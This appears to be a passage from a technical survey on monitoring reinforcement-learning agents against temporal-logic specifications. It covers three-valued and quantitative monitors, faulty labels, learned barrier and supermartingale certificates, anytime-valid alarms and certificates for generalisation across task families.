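Suppose the task is "always avoid green", written G ¬g, and the robot has driven for 1,000 steps without touching green. The verdict is still undecided, and would be after a million such steps, because the robot might enter green later. A single step in green violates the formula, and nothing the robot does afterwards can change that verdict.

A single step in blue confirms "eventually reach blue" (F b), but no finite run can refute it. No finite run can confirm or refute "visit blue infinitely often" (G F b), because a robot that has visited blue 500 times might never return, and one that has never visited it might start visiting it regularly.

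The endless tasks in SpecRLBench combine such a demand with a ban, as in G F b ∧ G F g ∧ G ¬(y ∨ m). Entering yellow or magenta violates this formula, but no finite run can confirm that it holds. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if a final verdict is still possible after every undecided run. This one is monitorable because the robot could always enter yellow, but the monitor may still never reach a verdict. It returns "undecided" at every step if the robot parks on empty floor forever, which violates the formula, or alternates between blue and green forever, which satisfies it.

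### Step limits and visit counts

Guo and colleagues define the success rate as zero for endless tasks, so they class every run that reaches the step limit without a violation as "others". GenZ-LTL violated the formula in 4 per cent of runs on the floor's recurrence tasks. The remaining 96 per cent are "others", whether the robot kept touring the zones or stood still. The number of visits to accepting states is meant to distinguish these cases.

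The average number of visits to accepting states only partly shows whether robots satisfy the specification. An average of 55 could mean that every robot made about 55 visits, or that half made 110 and the rest got stuck immediately. A robot that made 55 visits and then jammed in a corner scores the same as one that spread them over the whole run, although only the second seems likely to continue. Recording the time of the last visit would help distinguish the two. The count also depends on how the automaton is built. Adding an accepting state that the automaton occupies for one step whenever the robot arrives in blue could double the count without changing which infinite runs the automaton accepts.

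Many identical rounds do not prove that the robot will go on forever. Some forms of model checking do rely on repetition, because a system that returns to exactly the same state can repeat the loop. Bauer and colleagues explain why this argument fails for monitors, which usually see only part of the system's state. Two visits to blue can have the same label but different positions and speeds, and even if the full state were the same, a random policy might act differently the second time.

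The violation rates suggest that both agents would eventually break the ban. If an agent has the same small risk of breaking it on every trip between zones, a violation is certain over an infinite run, so its probability of success on the infinite reading is zero. On the recurrence tasks, the published rates and counts imply about 210 trips before a violation for DeepLTL and about 2,700 for GenZ-LTL. These estimates assume a constant risk per trip, but they describe the difference between the two agents better than the visit counts of 45 and 55 do.

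### Degrees of satisfaction

A three-valued monitor gives the same verdict to a robot that barely misses green and one that stays well clear of it. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, replace the verdict with a number between 0 and 1. Their labelling function gives each proposition a value in this range, so "green" might be 0.4 when the robot is fairly close to a green zone. The value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ, and the value of "φ₁ and φ₂" is the lower of the two values, as in the SPECTRL language. "Always φ" takes the lowest value of φ over the run, and "eventually φ" takes the highest. For φ₁ U φ₂ ("φ₁ until φ₂"), each step j gets the minimum of φ₂ at j and φ₁ at all earlier steps, and the result is the highest of these minimums.

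The table shows an invented run for ¬g U b.

| Step | Green | Blue | Value of ¬g U b so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At step 2, the robot has almost reached blue, but its earlier approach to green limits the value to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The monitor can keep the lowest and highest values so far in a few registers, so it does not need to store the run. The monitor's number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

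Whether 0.6 counts as success depends on the chosen cut-off and on how the labelling function converts distances into values. The minimum also does not reflect repetition, so a robot that approaches green once gets the same value as one that does so a hundred times. Because the method evaluates finite runs, "always avoid green" can have the value 1 after 1,000 steps even if the robot would enter green on the next step.

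Adalat and Belardinelli use these numbers as training rewards. They compared a hand-written reward, a true-or-false monitor and a quantitative monitor in 12 environments, including pole balancing, small grid worlds and a walking robot. They scored the agents on a separate measure of task completion, which was hidden from the agents. The quantitative monitor scored higher than the true-or-false one in 11 environments. It raised task completion from 5 to 95 per cent in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, and from 45 to 72 per cent in Pendulum. The other nine gains were 7 points or less. In Frozen Lake, the true-or-false monitor scored higher, by 62 to 59, which contradicts the paper's claim that quantitative monitors are consistently at least as good. The hand-written reward did best in most environments. The experiment suggests that degrees of satisfaction can help an agent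 learn, but it did not test whether they are a good way to score a trained agent.

### Monitors without access to the full state

Some SpecRLBench robots see the floor only through a camera, but the benchmark's monitor still receives the true propositions from the simulator. Outside a simulator, the monitor may also have only noisy sensors. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The safety rule concerns the true distance to the vehicles, but the monitor has only camera-based estimates of their positions.

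Their monitor therefore estimates the probability, or risk, that the system will break the rule within the next h steps, given the observations so far. It uses a hidden Markov model, which contains the system's possible states, the probabilities of moving between them and the probabilities of each observation in each state. Skurka and colleagues learn these probabilities from a limited number of sample runs, so they estimate an interval for each transition instead of a single number. The monitor then reports the highest risk that the intervals allow.

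For example, suppose the observations fit both a safe situation with a risk of 0.05 and a dangerous one with a risk of 0.5. If the probability of the dangerous one is 20 per cent, the overall risk is 0.14. If the intervals allow a probability from 10 to 30 per cent, the cautious estimate uses 30 per cent and is 0.185. With an alarm threshold of 0.15, only the cautious monitor raises the alarm. Skurka and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, this monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that has the true model. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular run, because the observations may be misleading.

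They tested the method on models of the airport, two robots, one observing the other, and the game snakes and ladders. On one of the two-robot models, ordinary hidden Markov models underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval models almost always overestimated it. In nearly all the tests, the interval monitors missed fewer dangerous situations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold and raised only a modest number of extra false alarms. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner did not receive some of the system's variables. Two methods that estimated the risk directly from observations, without a model, were much less accurate.

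The method does not yet scale well. On a two-robot model with 2,161 states, learning took about 110 seconds and each risk estimate 20 milliseconds. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from ideal, and a test with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The learner also requires a list of the states and possible transitions in advance. The coloured floor has continuous positions and speeds, so a tester would first have to divide these into a finite number of states. Skurka and colleagues did not test any reinforcement learning agents.

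### Wrong labels

In the following run of the magenta task, the detector makes one mistake, reporting magenta at step 1 when the robot is on empty floor.

| Step | True zone | Correct verdict | Detected zone | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | undecided | none | undecided |
| 1 | none | undecided | magenta | undecided |
| 2 | yellow | broken | yellow | undecided |
| 3 | magenta | broken | magenta | undecided |
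| 4 | blue | broken | blue | satisfied |

The detector correctly identifies yellow at step 2, but by then the monitor has moved on to the second half of the task, where yellow is allowed. The monitor therefore reports "satisfied" for a run that broke the formula. If the agent used the same detector to choose its subgoals, it would also head for blue too early and might never visit magenta, and the monitor would still report success.

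Because "broken" is final, one false report of a forbidden zone is enough to fail a clean run. Suppose a detector wrongly reports green at one step in 1,000, independently at each step. GenZ-LTL's successful runs on the short floor formulas took 253 steps on average. On the magenta task, where green is forbidden throughout, about 22 per cent of clean runs of that length would be wrongly marked as broken. GenZ-LTL's published violation rate on the short formulas is 1 per cent, so false violations would far outnumber real ones. Occasional missed detections matter less, since a robot usually spends several steps in a zone. But if the detector draws the boundary of green too tightly, it can miss every step of a shallow crossing.

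Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating labels from the robot's true position on the floor and from contact information for the arm. Their scores therefore don't show how the same agents would perform with an imperfect detector. Quantitative monitors depend even more on the labelling function, because it must supply a sensible value as well as the right proposition. Skurka and colleagues allow for noisy observations during monitoring, but learn their models from sample runs in which the true states are known.

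### Late verdicts and hidden mistakes

The three-valued monitor gives its verdict as soon as the labels seen so far logically determine it, but this can be too late to prevent a violation. Suppose a robot must avoid the green zone but is sliding towards it too fast to stop. The verdict remains undecided until the robot enters the zone, because the formula contains no information about speed or braking, and a sequence of labels without green is still logically possible.

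The monitor can also miss the step at which success became impossible. On the floor where entering purple removes the green zones, a robot that has to visit both colours fails as soon as it enters purple before green. The monitor remains undecided until the time limit, perhaps hundreds of steps later, and the run counts as unfinished. With the extra rule that green never follows purple, the monitor could report the failure at once, but a tester would have to know about the trap in advance to add that rule.

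A quantitative monitor gives some warning near a forbidden zone, because the value of "avoid green" falls as the robot approaches, but it gives no warning in the purple trap, where the value for green stops rising. The risk monitor of Skurka and colleagues is designed to warn before a violation, but only within a chosen horizon, 20 steps in the two-robot tests. A robot may have taken the wrong turn long before that. Locating the mistake would require a measure of whether the agent can still complete the task from each state, which certificate functions are meant to provide.

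## What does a learned certificate function add to a monitor?

A formula-based monitor cannot give a verdict while a robot circles in a trap, because the labels alone do not rule out success. A certificate function adds information by assigning a number to every state, with conditions that limit how that number may change in one step. If the conditions hold at every state the policy can reach, the policy satisfies the specification. A monitor can therefore check each step against the conditions and raise an alarm before it could reach a verdict from the formula alone. The function is usually a neural network fitted to data, so an alarm can also mean that the network is wrong. Each certificate in this section covers one policy on one task, not a family of tasks.

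### A value that falls until the goal

Take a fixed policy in an environment without randomness, and let s′ be the state that follows s under that policy. Suppose a function C meets two conditions for some fixed ε > 0:

- C(s) ≥ 0 for every state s;
- C(s′) ≤ C(s) − ε for every state s outside the goal.

The policy then reaches the goal within C(s₀)/ε steps of the starting state s₀. To prove this, suppose the states s₀ to sₙ₋₁ all lie outside the goal. Each of the n steps from these states lowers C by at least ε, so C(sₙ) ≤ C(s₀) − nε. Since C(sₙ) cannot be negative, n is at most C(s₀)/ε. For example, with C(s₀) = 12 and ε = 0.5, the robot arrives within 24 steps.

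A certificate function does not prove that a system reaches its goal if its falls can be arbitrarily small. For example, a robot that halves its distance to a point at every step gets closer forever and never arrives. Control theorists use a related condition in Lyapunov functions, which are zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and always falling outside the goal. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses such functions to show that a system converges to its goal, which does not require it to arrive in finite time.

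The proof also implies that a run that never reaches the goal must break the second condition at some point, and within 25 steps in the example. A monitor can check for this. On the floor where purple removes the green zones, it could use a certificate to detect the failure well before the time limit.

However, the alarm may not go off at the step where the robot goes wrong. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, a run that ends in the trap was bound to end there from its first step. No function can meet the conditions along the whole run, but the step at which they fail depends on the function. For example, a function that mostly measures distance to the next zone might keep decreasing for some time after the robot has entered the purple zone.

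### A barrier between safe and unsafe states

A barrier function B deals with avoidance. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, time is continuous and Ḃ is the rate at which B changes as the system moves:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- Ḃ(x) + B(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0.

The third condition means that B can never fall at a rate greater than its current value. B is therefore at least B(0)e⁻ᵗ at time t, so it never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

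For the robot sliding towards green, a barrier can account for braking distance. Let d be the distance to the edge of green (negative inside it), v the speed towards it and b the strongest possible braking. Then B = d − v²/(2b) is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. With b = 1, a robot 3 units from green at speed 3 needs 4.5 units to stop, so B = −1.5. The negative value means the robot can no longer avoid green.

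### Certificates for random environments

In a random environment, even a good policy sometimes has bad luck, so a certificate can only require its value to fall on average. A quantity that never rises on average, given what has happened so far, is a supermartingale. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combine reaching and avoiding in one such function. For a required success probability p < 1, their function V must satisfy:

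- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

Here E[V(x′)] is the average value after the next step. If p = 0.9, the value starts at 1 or less and must rise to at least 10 before the system can become unsafe. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c, so at most 10 per cent of runs reach 10. Because the value falls by ε on average at each step, a run cannot continue forever without reaching either 10 or the goal, so the remaining runs reach the goal.

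A single rise in V does not contradict such a certificate, which requires V to fall only on average. Suppose V is 2 now and the next value is 1 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. The average next value is 1.6, so V falls by 0.4 on average even though it sometimes doubles.

Supermartingales can also certify tasks that never end. For "visit blue again and again", the certificate's value must fall on average outside blue but may rise to any level in blue, so that it can fall again before the next visit. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) covers every LTL formula by combining the environment with an automaton, and proves that ordinary reinforcement learning can supply the certificate. In the blue example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in blue, and V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward of its policy π from state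 s. Then W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s) is a valid certificate, provided that the policy returns to blue with probability 1 and its expected return time has an upper limit H.

However, the guaranteed fall can be very small. It is (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 100 when γ = 0.99 and H = 100. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on finite grid worlds, where they could solve for the values exactly, but a neural network's estimate could easily be off by more than 0.004.

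### How a network learns a certificate

Some conditions can be built into the network. A softplus output, for example, is always positive. Training has to enforce the others by penalising each violation. For a barrier function, Yu and colleagues add three averages:

- max(−B(x), 0) over sampled starting states;
- max(B(x), 0) over sampled unsafe states;
- max(−Ḃ(x) − B(x), 0) over sampled states where B is not negative.

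A starting state with B = −0.3 adds 0.3 to the first sum, and one with B = 0.3 adds nothing. Many methods train the policy and the certificate together, so the penalty also pushes the policy towards behaviour that the network can certify.

Randomness makes the penalty less reliable, because the condition is about the average next value and the learner sees only samples. Žikelić and colleagues average over several simulated next states. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only one, because a robot in operation can't return to the same state to sample again. The condition holds in the example above, where the value goes from 2 to either 1 or 4, but the single-sample penalty is 2 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest. It therefore averages 0.4 and pushes the network away from a correct certificate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge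 that the resulting function may not be valid.

### Checking sampled states or a whole region

A training penalty of zero means only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. They may still fail at states in between, even if a million more samples show no violation. Verification has to establish that the conditions hold at every state in a region.

Žikelić and colleagues do this with a grid and a limit on how fast the functions can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance τ changes its output by at most Lτ. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the environment's transition function and the policy. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, it is enough to check the stricter condition

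E[V(x′)] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1),

at the grid points. The extra margin τK covers the largest possible change in V(x) and in the average next value between a grid point and its surroundings. With K = 6 and τ = 0.02, the value must fall by more than 0.12 at each point. If it falls by only 0.1, the check fails, but a grid with τ = 0.01 needs a margin of just 0.06 and the check succeeds. For the conditions on starting and unsafe states, the verifier calculates bounds on V over each whole grid cell.

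When a check fails, the verifier passes the offending states to the learner, which retrains the networks for another check. With a limit of three hours, the method guaranteed a probability of success over infinitely long runs of at least 93.3 per cent on a two-dimensional system, 92.1 per cent on an inverted pendulum and 90.4 per cent on a collision-avoidance task. These figures are proven bounds, not success rates from a sample.

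The method did less well at judging an existing agent. Žikelić and colleagues trained three policies only briefly, then tried to fit a certificate to each without changing the policy, and all three attempts failed. When the loop could also change the policy, it verified 96.7 per cent on the two-dimensional system and 80.9 per cent on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. A failed attempt does not show that a policy is unsafe, because the learner may have missed a valid certificate.

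Verification also requires the transition function and the noise distribution, which a reinforcement learning agent normally does not have. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with a further complication, which is that some networks' outputs have kinks where the rate Ḃ is not defined in the usual way. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends learned and verified certificates to random systems in continuous time, using bounds propagated through the network layer by layer.

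### Monitoring the certificate along with the run

A tester who has no model of the environment can still check the conditions at the states that a run visits. Yu and colleagues built two monitors to do this.

The first, CertPM, warns when the system enters an unsafe state, when B is negative, or when the third barrier condition fails. It estimates Ḃ from two successive observations, so it checks that condition one observation late. Suppose the sliding robot is 3.5 units from green and moves towards it at speed 2 without braking. Its braking distance is 2, so B = 1.5. After 0.1 seconds B is 1.3, so CertPM estimates Ḃ as −2. Since −2 + 1.5 is negative, CertPM now warns, although the robot could still stop 1.3 units short of green. If a system only has to approach its goal in the limit, no finite run can violate the property, but CertPM can still report that a Lyapunov function has stopped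 falling.

The second monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could enter an unsafe state, how soon B could become negative and how soon the third condition could fail. For each, it searches for the acceleration, within a known physical limit, that would cause the failure soonest, so the estimate is a worst case, not a forecast of what the policy will do. PredPM warns when any of these times falls below a threshold the user sets. (The paper's formal definition reverses the inequality.) In example runs, the barrier estimate triggered a warning before the unsafe-region estimate did, but Yu and colleagues do not report how often such warnings came in time.

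Both monitors were used to repair a policy and its barrier. A delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 other drones. During 1,000 runs, the monitors collected the states that triggered warnings as new training data, while a simpler monitor collected only unsafe states. The table gives averages over 50 further runs, as percentages of the running time.

| Training data for the repair | States collected | Time outside unsafe states | Time the third condition held |
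|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99 | 45.38 |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61 | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13 | 90.66 |
| PredPM, fewest warnings | 146 | 99.06 | 90.11 |
| PredPM, most warnings | 1,000 | 99.09 | 91.67 |

PredPM repaired the policy better with 146 states than the simple monitor did with 878. Data from certificate violations was therefore more useful than data from collisions alone, probably because it included states from before the collision. The differences between CertPM and PredPM are too small to rank them. Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that a repair improves the policy, and they recommend starting from a policy that is already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

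### Verifying only the region ahead

CertPM checks single states, so it can miss a fault right beside the path. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) combines monitoring with verification. At each observation, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time, then checks the certificate throughout that region. It needs a model of the system and limits on the control inputs, but not the policy.

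The saving comes from ignoring most of the state space. In six dimensions, a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10¹² points, while a single path needs only about 100. The region ahead is wider than a path, so the saving is smaller than this, and it shrinks as the monitor looks further ahead.

Timing matters too, because the system keeps moving during the check. Suppose observations arrive every 0.1 seconds and a fail-safe needs h seconds to take effect. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate condition holds for the next h seconds if each check covers h + 0.2 seconds and finishes within 0.1 seconds.

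The test case was a satellite that approaches another one while staying within its line of sight. Its state has three position and three velocity dimensions. The barrier B is a ReLU network, which divides the state space into pieces on which it is linear. When the region ahead touches an unsafe state, the monitor finds the pieces where B = 0 and checks those that the satellite could reach. Verifying the whole state space took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It did not finish within two hours for eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network, even when it predicted 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead.

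Full verification had also found a fault in the barrier with 16 layers. When the monitor looked 40 steps ahead, it detected a violation in 5 of 323 runs with this barrier. At 200 steps, it detected one in 181 runs. The number rose because the monitor checked a larger region, including states that the satellite might never have visited, not because the satellite behaved worse. As Henzinger and colleagues point out, an incorrect certificate may still be good enough in part of the state space. But near the edge of the certified region, the number of pieces to check can grow, and a fail-safe may come too late.

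### Limiting false alarms

Neither of these methods allows for randomness, which can make a valid certificate's value rise by chance. If a monitor tested each of 400 steps separately, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, at least one false alarm would be almost certain. Cao and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence over the whole episode.

Their barrier has the opposite sign convention. It is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and must not rise on average. The system then stays safe forever with a probability of at least 1 − B(x₀). Training can ensure the first two conditions by construction, so the monitor tests only the third:

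1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Before each step, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1/B(x), using only what has happened so far.
3. After the step, multiply the score by 1 + λ(B(x′) − B(x)).
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 1/α.

If the certificate is valid, these factors average at most 1, so the score is a supermartingale. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by the inequality used earlier. With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20 and the chance of a false alarm in any one episode is at most 5 per cent, no matter when the monitor stops. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 episodes to at most 5 per cent, a tester could set α to 0.0005 in each.

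The choice of stake affects only how well the monitor detects faults. If λ is always 1/B(x), the score is the current barrier value divided by the starting value, so if the barrier value falls from 0.4 to 0.02 and climbs back to 0.4, the score returns to 1. A monitor that bets nothing during the fall and the maximum during the climb would reach a score of 20. Cao and colleagues approximate this by betting only when the sum of recent changes in the barrier value, with older changes given less weight, is positive. On one system with an invalid barrier, this adaptive rule raised alarms more than 5 per cent of the time from 78 per cent of the starting states, compared with 24 per cent for the fixed rule.

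The threshold can also change during an episode. A "patient" monitor requires stronger evidence early in the episode and keeps the same limit on false alarms, while an "impatient" one needs less evidence early on, which raises the limit.

### Three causes of an alarm

An alarm can result from noise, a badly fitted certificate or unsafe behaviour, and the tests by Cao and colleagues include cases of each. The figures below are percentages of runs with the adaptive rule and no intervention. The first three rows use a patient monitor with α = 0.05, and the last row uses an impatient one with α = 0.1.

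| System | Barrier | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional system | valid | at most 0.1 from any start | 0 |
| Oscillator with an added disturbance | no longer valid | 47.3 | 0 |
| Oscillator with a learned policy | invalid | 46.7 | 42.9 |
| Robot arm with injected faults | learned, not verified | 76.1 | 46.1 |

The one-dimensional system shows the effect of noise alone. Its next state is (0.5 + 1.5ξ)x(1 − x²), where ξ is a random number between −1 and 1, and its barrier is x². The state can never leave the safe region between −1 and 1, because the next state is always within 0.77 of zero. Even so, the barrier rises in about a third of steps near zero. A monitor that warned at every rise would give frequent false alarms there, whereas the accumulated score almost never reached the threshold.

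After a disturbance began at step 100 in the first oscillator test, the old barrier no longer matched how the system moved. The alarms correctly signalled that the certificate no longer held, but no run became unsafe. Retraining the barrier removed all the alarms. The drone's barrier was also poorly fitted before the repair, since its third condition failed far more often than the drone was in an unsafe state. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the barrier's fit more directly with a ship whose policy was already almost perfectly safe. When they retrained only its barrier, certificate violations dropped sharply.

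For the second oscillator, the barrier was invalid and the policy often left the safe region. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe runs from 42.9 to 22.7 per cent. Alarms occurred in 46.7 per cent of all runs and prevented an exit in about 20 per cent. The other alarms came too late or in runs that would have stayed safe.

The robot arm followed a pre-trained policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Cao and colleagues disturbed it in six ways, for example by rotating its movement commands or pushing its hand. The arm left the permitted workspace in 83 of 180 disturbed runs, and stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 19. Many of the exits that the alarm missed happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. None of the 30 undisturbed runs triggered an alarm, although the impatient setting guarantees only that the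 false-alarm rate is at most about 27 per cent. Stopping the arm prevents harm but does not help it finish its task. Completed tasks fell from 12 to 10, and rose to 101 only after Cao and colleagues corrected the policy's commands.

A tester can separate the causes of alarms by changing one thing at a time. Repeating a step from the same state in a simulator shows whether a rise in the certificate's value was chance or a trend. Refitting the certificate while keeping the policy fixed shows how many alarms came from the fit. Running a formula-based monitor on the same runs shows which runs broke the specification.

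The absence of alarms also needs scrutiny. Under Cao and colleagues' convention, a barrier B equal to 1 everywhere meets all three conditions and never triggers an alarm. But the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 1 − B(x₀), which is then zero.

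## How is one certificate trained for a whole family of tasks?

A certificate for one policy on one task cannot be used to compare several agents on tasks none of them has practised, so Subramanian and colleagues add the task's number as a second input. Their certificate of correct generalisation, from June 2026, is a function C(s, i) that gives a value to state s in task Tᵢ of an inductive family, where the start or the goal shifts by a fixed rule from one task to the next. They fit the function to example runs from the first few tasks, then check agents' runs on later tasks against it. Ideally, a falling value shows that an agent is making progress, even on a task that wasn't used to fit the function.

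Two assumptions simplify the definition. The environment has no randomness, so the value must fall at every step, not just on average. Unsafe states are final, so a car that hits an obstacle stays there and its run fails.

### The four conditions

Each task comes with a finite set of example runs, which may be empty. A function C is a certificate for these runs if it meets four conditions:

1. C(s, i) ≥ 0 at every safe state s of an example run for Tᵢ.
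2. Each task has a fixed εᵢ > 0 such that, at every step of an example run from a safe state s to the next state s′ before the goal is reached, C(s, i) > C(s′, i) + εᵢ and C(s′, i) ≥ 0.
3. The value at the goal in every example run for Tᵢ is higher than the value at the start of every example run for Tᵢ₊₁.
4. C(s, i) < 0 at every unsafe state s, for every task number i.

Conditions 1 and 2 are those of an ordinary certificate for reaching a goal, but apply only to the example runs. Condition 4 covers every unsafe state, including those that no example run reaches. Condition 3 links the tasks. As stated here, it follows the paper's wording, but the paper's printed formula uses a different comparison, and the difference affects how many tasks one certificate can cover.

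The link is easiest to understand with an example from *Certification-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, a 2025 workshop paper by Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal. A two-armed robot moves a tower of boxes, one box per task. Each task ends with the boxes arranged as they are at the start of the next, so a measure of the remaining work would keep falling from task to task. In the car family, the car doesn't start T₁ where it finished T₀, and the start of T₁ is no closer to completion, so condition 3 only reflects the order in which someone numbered the tasks.

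### Two tasks with invented values

Suppose the car makes one four-state run in each of T₀ and T₁, with ε = 0.5 in both tasks. The table compares a valid certificate with a badly fitted function. Its last row is a state inside the obstacle, which neither run visits.

| Task | State | Valid certificate | Badly fitted function | Conditions that the second function breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ | start | 9 | 9 | none |
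| T₀ | road | 7 | 6 | 2: the next value is higher |
| T₀ | road | 6 | 6.5 | none |
| T₀ | goal | 5 | 5 | 3: T₁ starts at 5.5 |
| T₁ | start | 4 | 5.5 | none |
| T₁ | road | 3 | 3 | none |
| T₁ | road | 2 | 1.5 | 2: the next value is negative |
| T₁ | goal | 1 | −0.5 | 1: the state is safe but its value is negative |
| both | obstacle | −1 | 0.2 | 4: the state is unsafe but its value is not negative |

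The value of −0.5 causes two violations, one at the goal and one at the state before it, because condition 2 also requires the next value to be non-negative. When Subramanian and colleagues test an agent, they count the states in its run where each condition fails. The certificate violation rate is the total as a percentage of the number of states.

### What the theorem covers

By the theorem, if a certificate exists for a set of example runs, every run in the set satisfies its task. In the proof, conditions 1 and 2 give the same step bound as for a single task, so a run reaches its goal within C(s₀, i)/εᵢ steps. In T₀ above, the valid certificate gives a bound of 9/0.5 = 18 steps, and the run takes three. No state up to the goal has a negative value, so by condition 4 none is unsafe.

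The proof never uses condition 3, which links the tasks, so the theorem would also hold for a collection of unrelated tasks.

The guarantee covers the example runs, not the agents that a tester later evaluates. A planner produced these runs and a program has already checked whether each one succeeded, so the tester learns nothing new about them from the theorem. The theorem's purpose is to show that the conditions describe real progress towards the goal.

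The sets of example runs are empty for held-out tasks, so conditions 1 to 3 do not constrain the certificate's values on those tasks. Suppose the example runs come from T₀ to T₄, and a function has correct values for those tasks but equals −1 at every state of every later task. This function is a valid certificate by the definition, yet a perfect agent would violate it at every state of T₅. Whether a certificate is useful on held-out tasks therefore depends on how the trained network extrapolates.

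The proof shows that if an agent's run meets conditions 1 and 2 at every step, and condition 4 holds, the run must eventually reach the goal. But test runs are finite. Most of the agents that Subramanian and colleagues evaluate train on the car in episodes of 30 steps. With a starting value of 9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 90 steps, so a car could lower the value correctly for 30 steps and still stop short of the goal. Conversely, a slow car may reach the goal but violate condition 2, because each step lowers the value by less than ε.

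*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives guarantees about unseen tasks under other assumptions, using only observed runs. For each sampled task, it calculates a lower bound on the policy's performance that holds with a chosen confidence, allowing for the limited number of runs. It then combines these bounds into one for unseen tasks from the same distribution. The held-out car tasks are not random draws from the same distribution as the training tasks, because they all come later in the sequence. A tester could use such a bound by drawing the training tasks at random from the whole family, but this would measure a different and usually easier kind of generalisation.

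### The stronger claim of 2025

The 2025 version has no obstacles. According to its theorem, a certificate exists if and only if the policies reach the goal in every task with probability 1. The certificate must be positive at every state, fall by more than εᵢ at each step within a task, and be higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.

To construct a certificate from successful runs, the proof sketch takes any strictly decreasing sequence of positive numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. If the run for task i has lᵢ steps, its j-th state gets the value

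C(sᵢ,ⱼ, i) = xᵢ₊₁ + (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)(lᵢ − j)/lᵢ.

The value falls evenly from xᵢ at the start to xᵢ₊₁ at the goal. As printed, this construction fails because the goal of one task and the start of the next both have the value xᵢ₊₁, but the condition requires the goal's value to be strictly higher. The sketch also gives states outside the runs the value 0, although the definition requires positive values everywhere. Both faults are easy to fix. With the sequence 10, 9, 8, 7, for example, the first task can use values from 10 to 9, the second can use values from 8 to 7, and every state outside the runs can have the value 1.

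The 2026 theorem is only that a certificate implies success. The converse is false because the definition allows several example runs per task. Suppose one run passes through state p and then q, another passes through q and then p, and both reach the goal safely. Condition 2 requires p to have a higher value than q because of the first run, and a lower value because of the second. No function can satisfy both requirements, so no certificate exists. A planner could produce this pair of runs, although a single deterministic policy could not.

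### Example runs from a planner

For each training task, Subramanian and colleagues sample many runs with a planner, and a program labels each run by whether it satisfies the task. The network is meant to learn conditions 1 to 3 from successful runs and condition 4 from runs that hit an obstacle.

The training set leaves out runs in which the car neither crashes nor arrives, because a longer run might have succeeded. The network therefore gets no examples of a car that circles or parks on the road, although agents can easily fail this way.

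In 2025, Subramanian and colleagues also tried fitting a separate certificate to each learning algorithm's own runs. Such a certificate reflects how that algorithm behaves, and an algorithm that cannot solve the training tasks cannot supply good examples. For the 2026 comparison, they fitted one certificate per family to the planner's runs and used it for every agent. This treats the agents more equally, but requires a planner that can solve the training tasks. They acknowledge that high-quality examples may not be available in complex or poorly understood environments, and that the examples must represent the wider family.

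### The four-part loss

A training program adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is zero when the example runs cause no penalties. For a run s₀, ..., s_l in task Tᵢ, where s_l is the first state in the goal or an obstacle, the loss of Subramanian and colleagues adds four terms:

- λ_safe · max(0, −C(sⱼ, i)) for every safe state sⱼ;
- max(0, C(sⱼ₊₁, i) + εᵢ − C(sⱼ, i)) for every step between two safe states;
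- if the run ends at the goal, max(0, C(s′₀, i + 1) + εᵢ − C(s_l, i)) for every example run of the next task, where s′₀ is the start of that run;
- if the run ends in an obstacle, λ_unsafe · max(0, C(s_l, i)).

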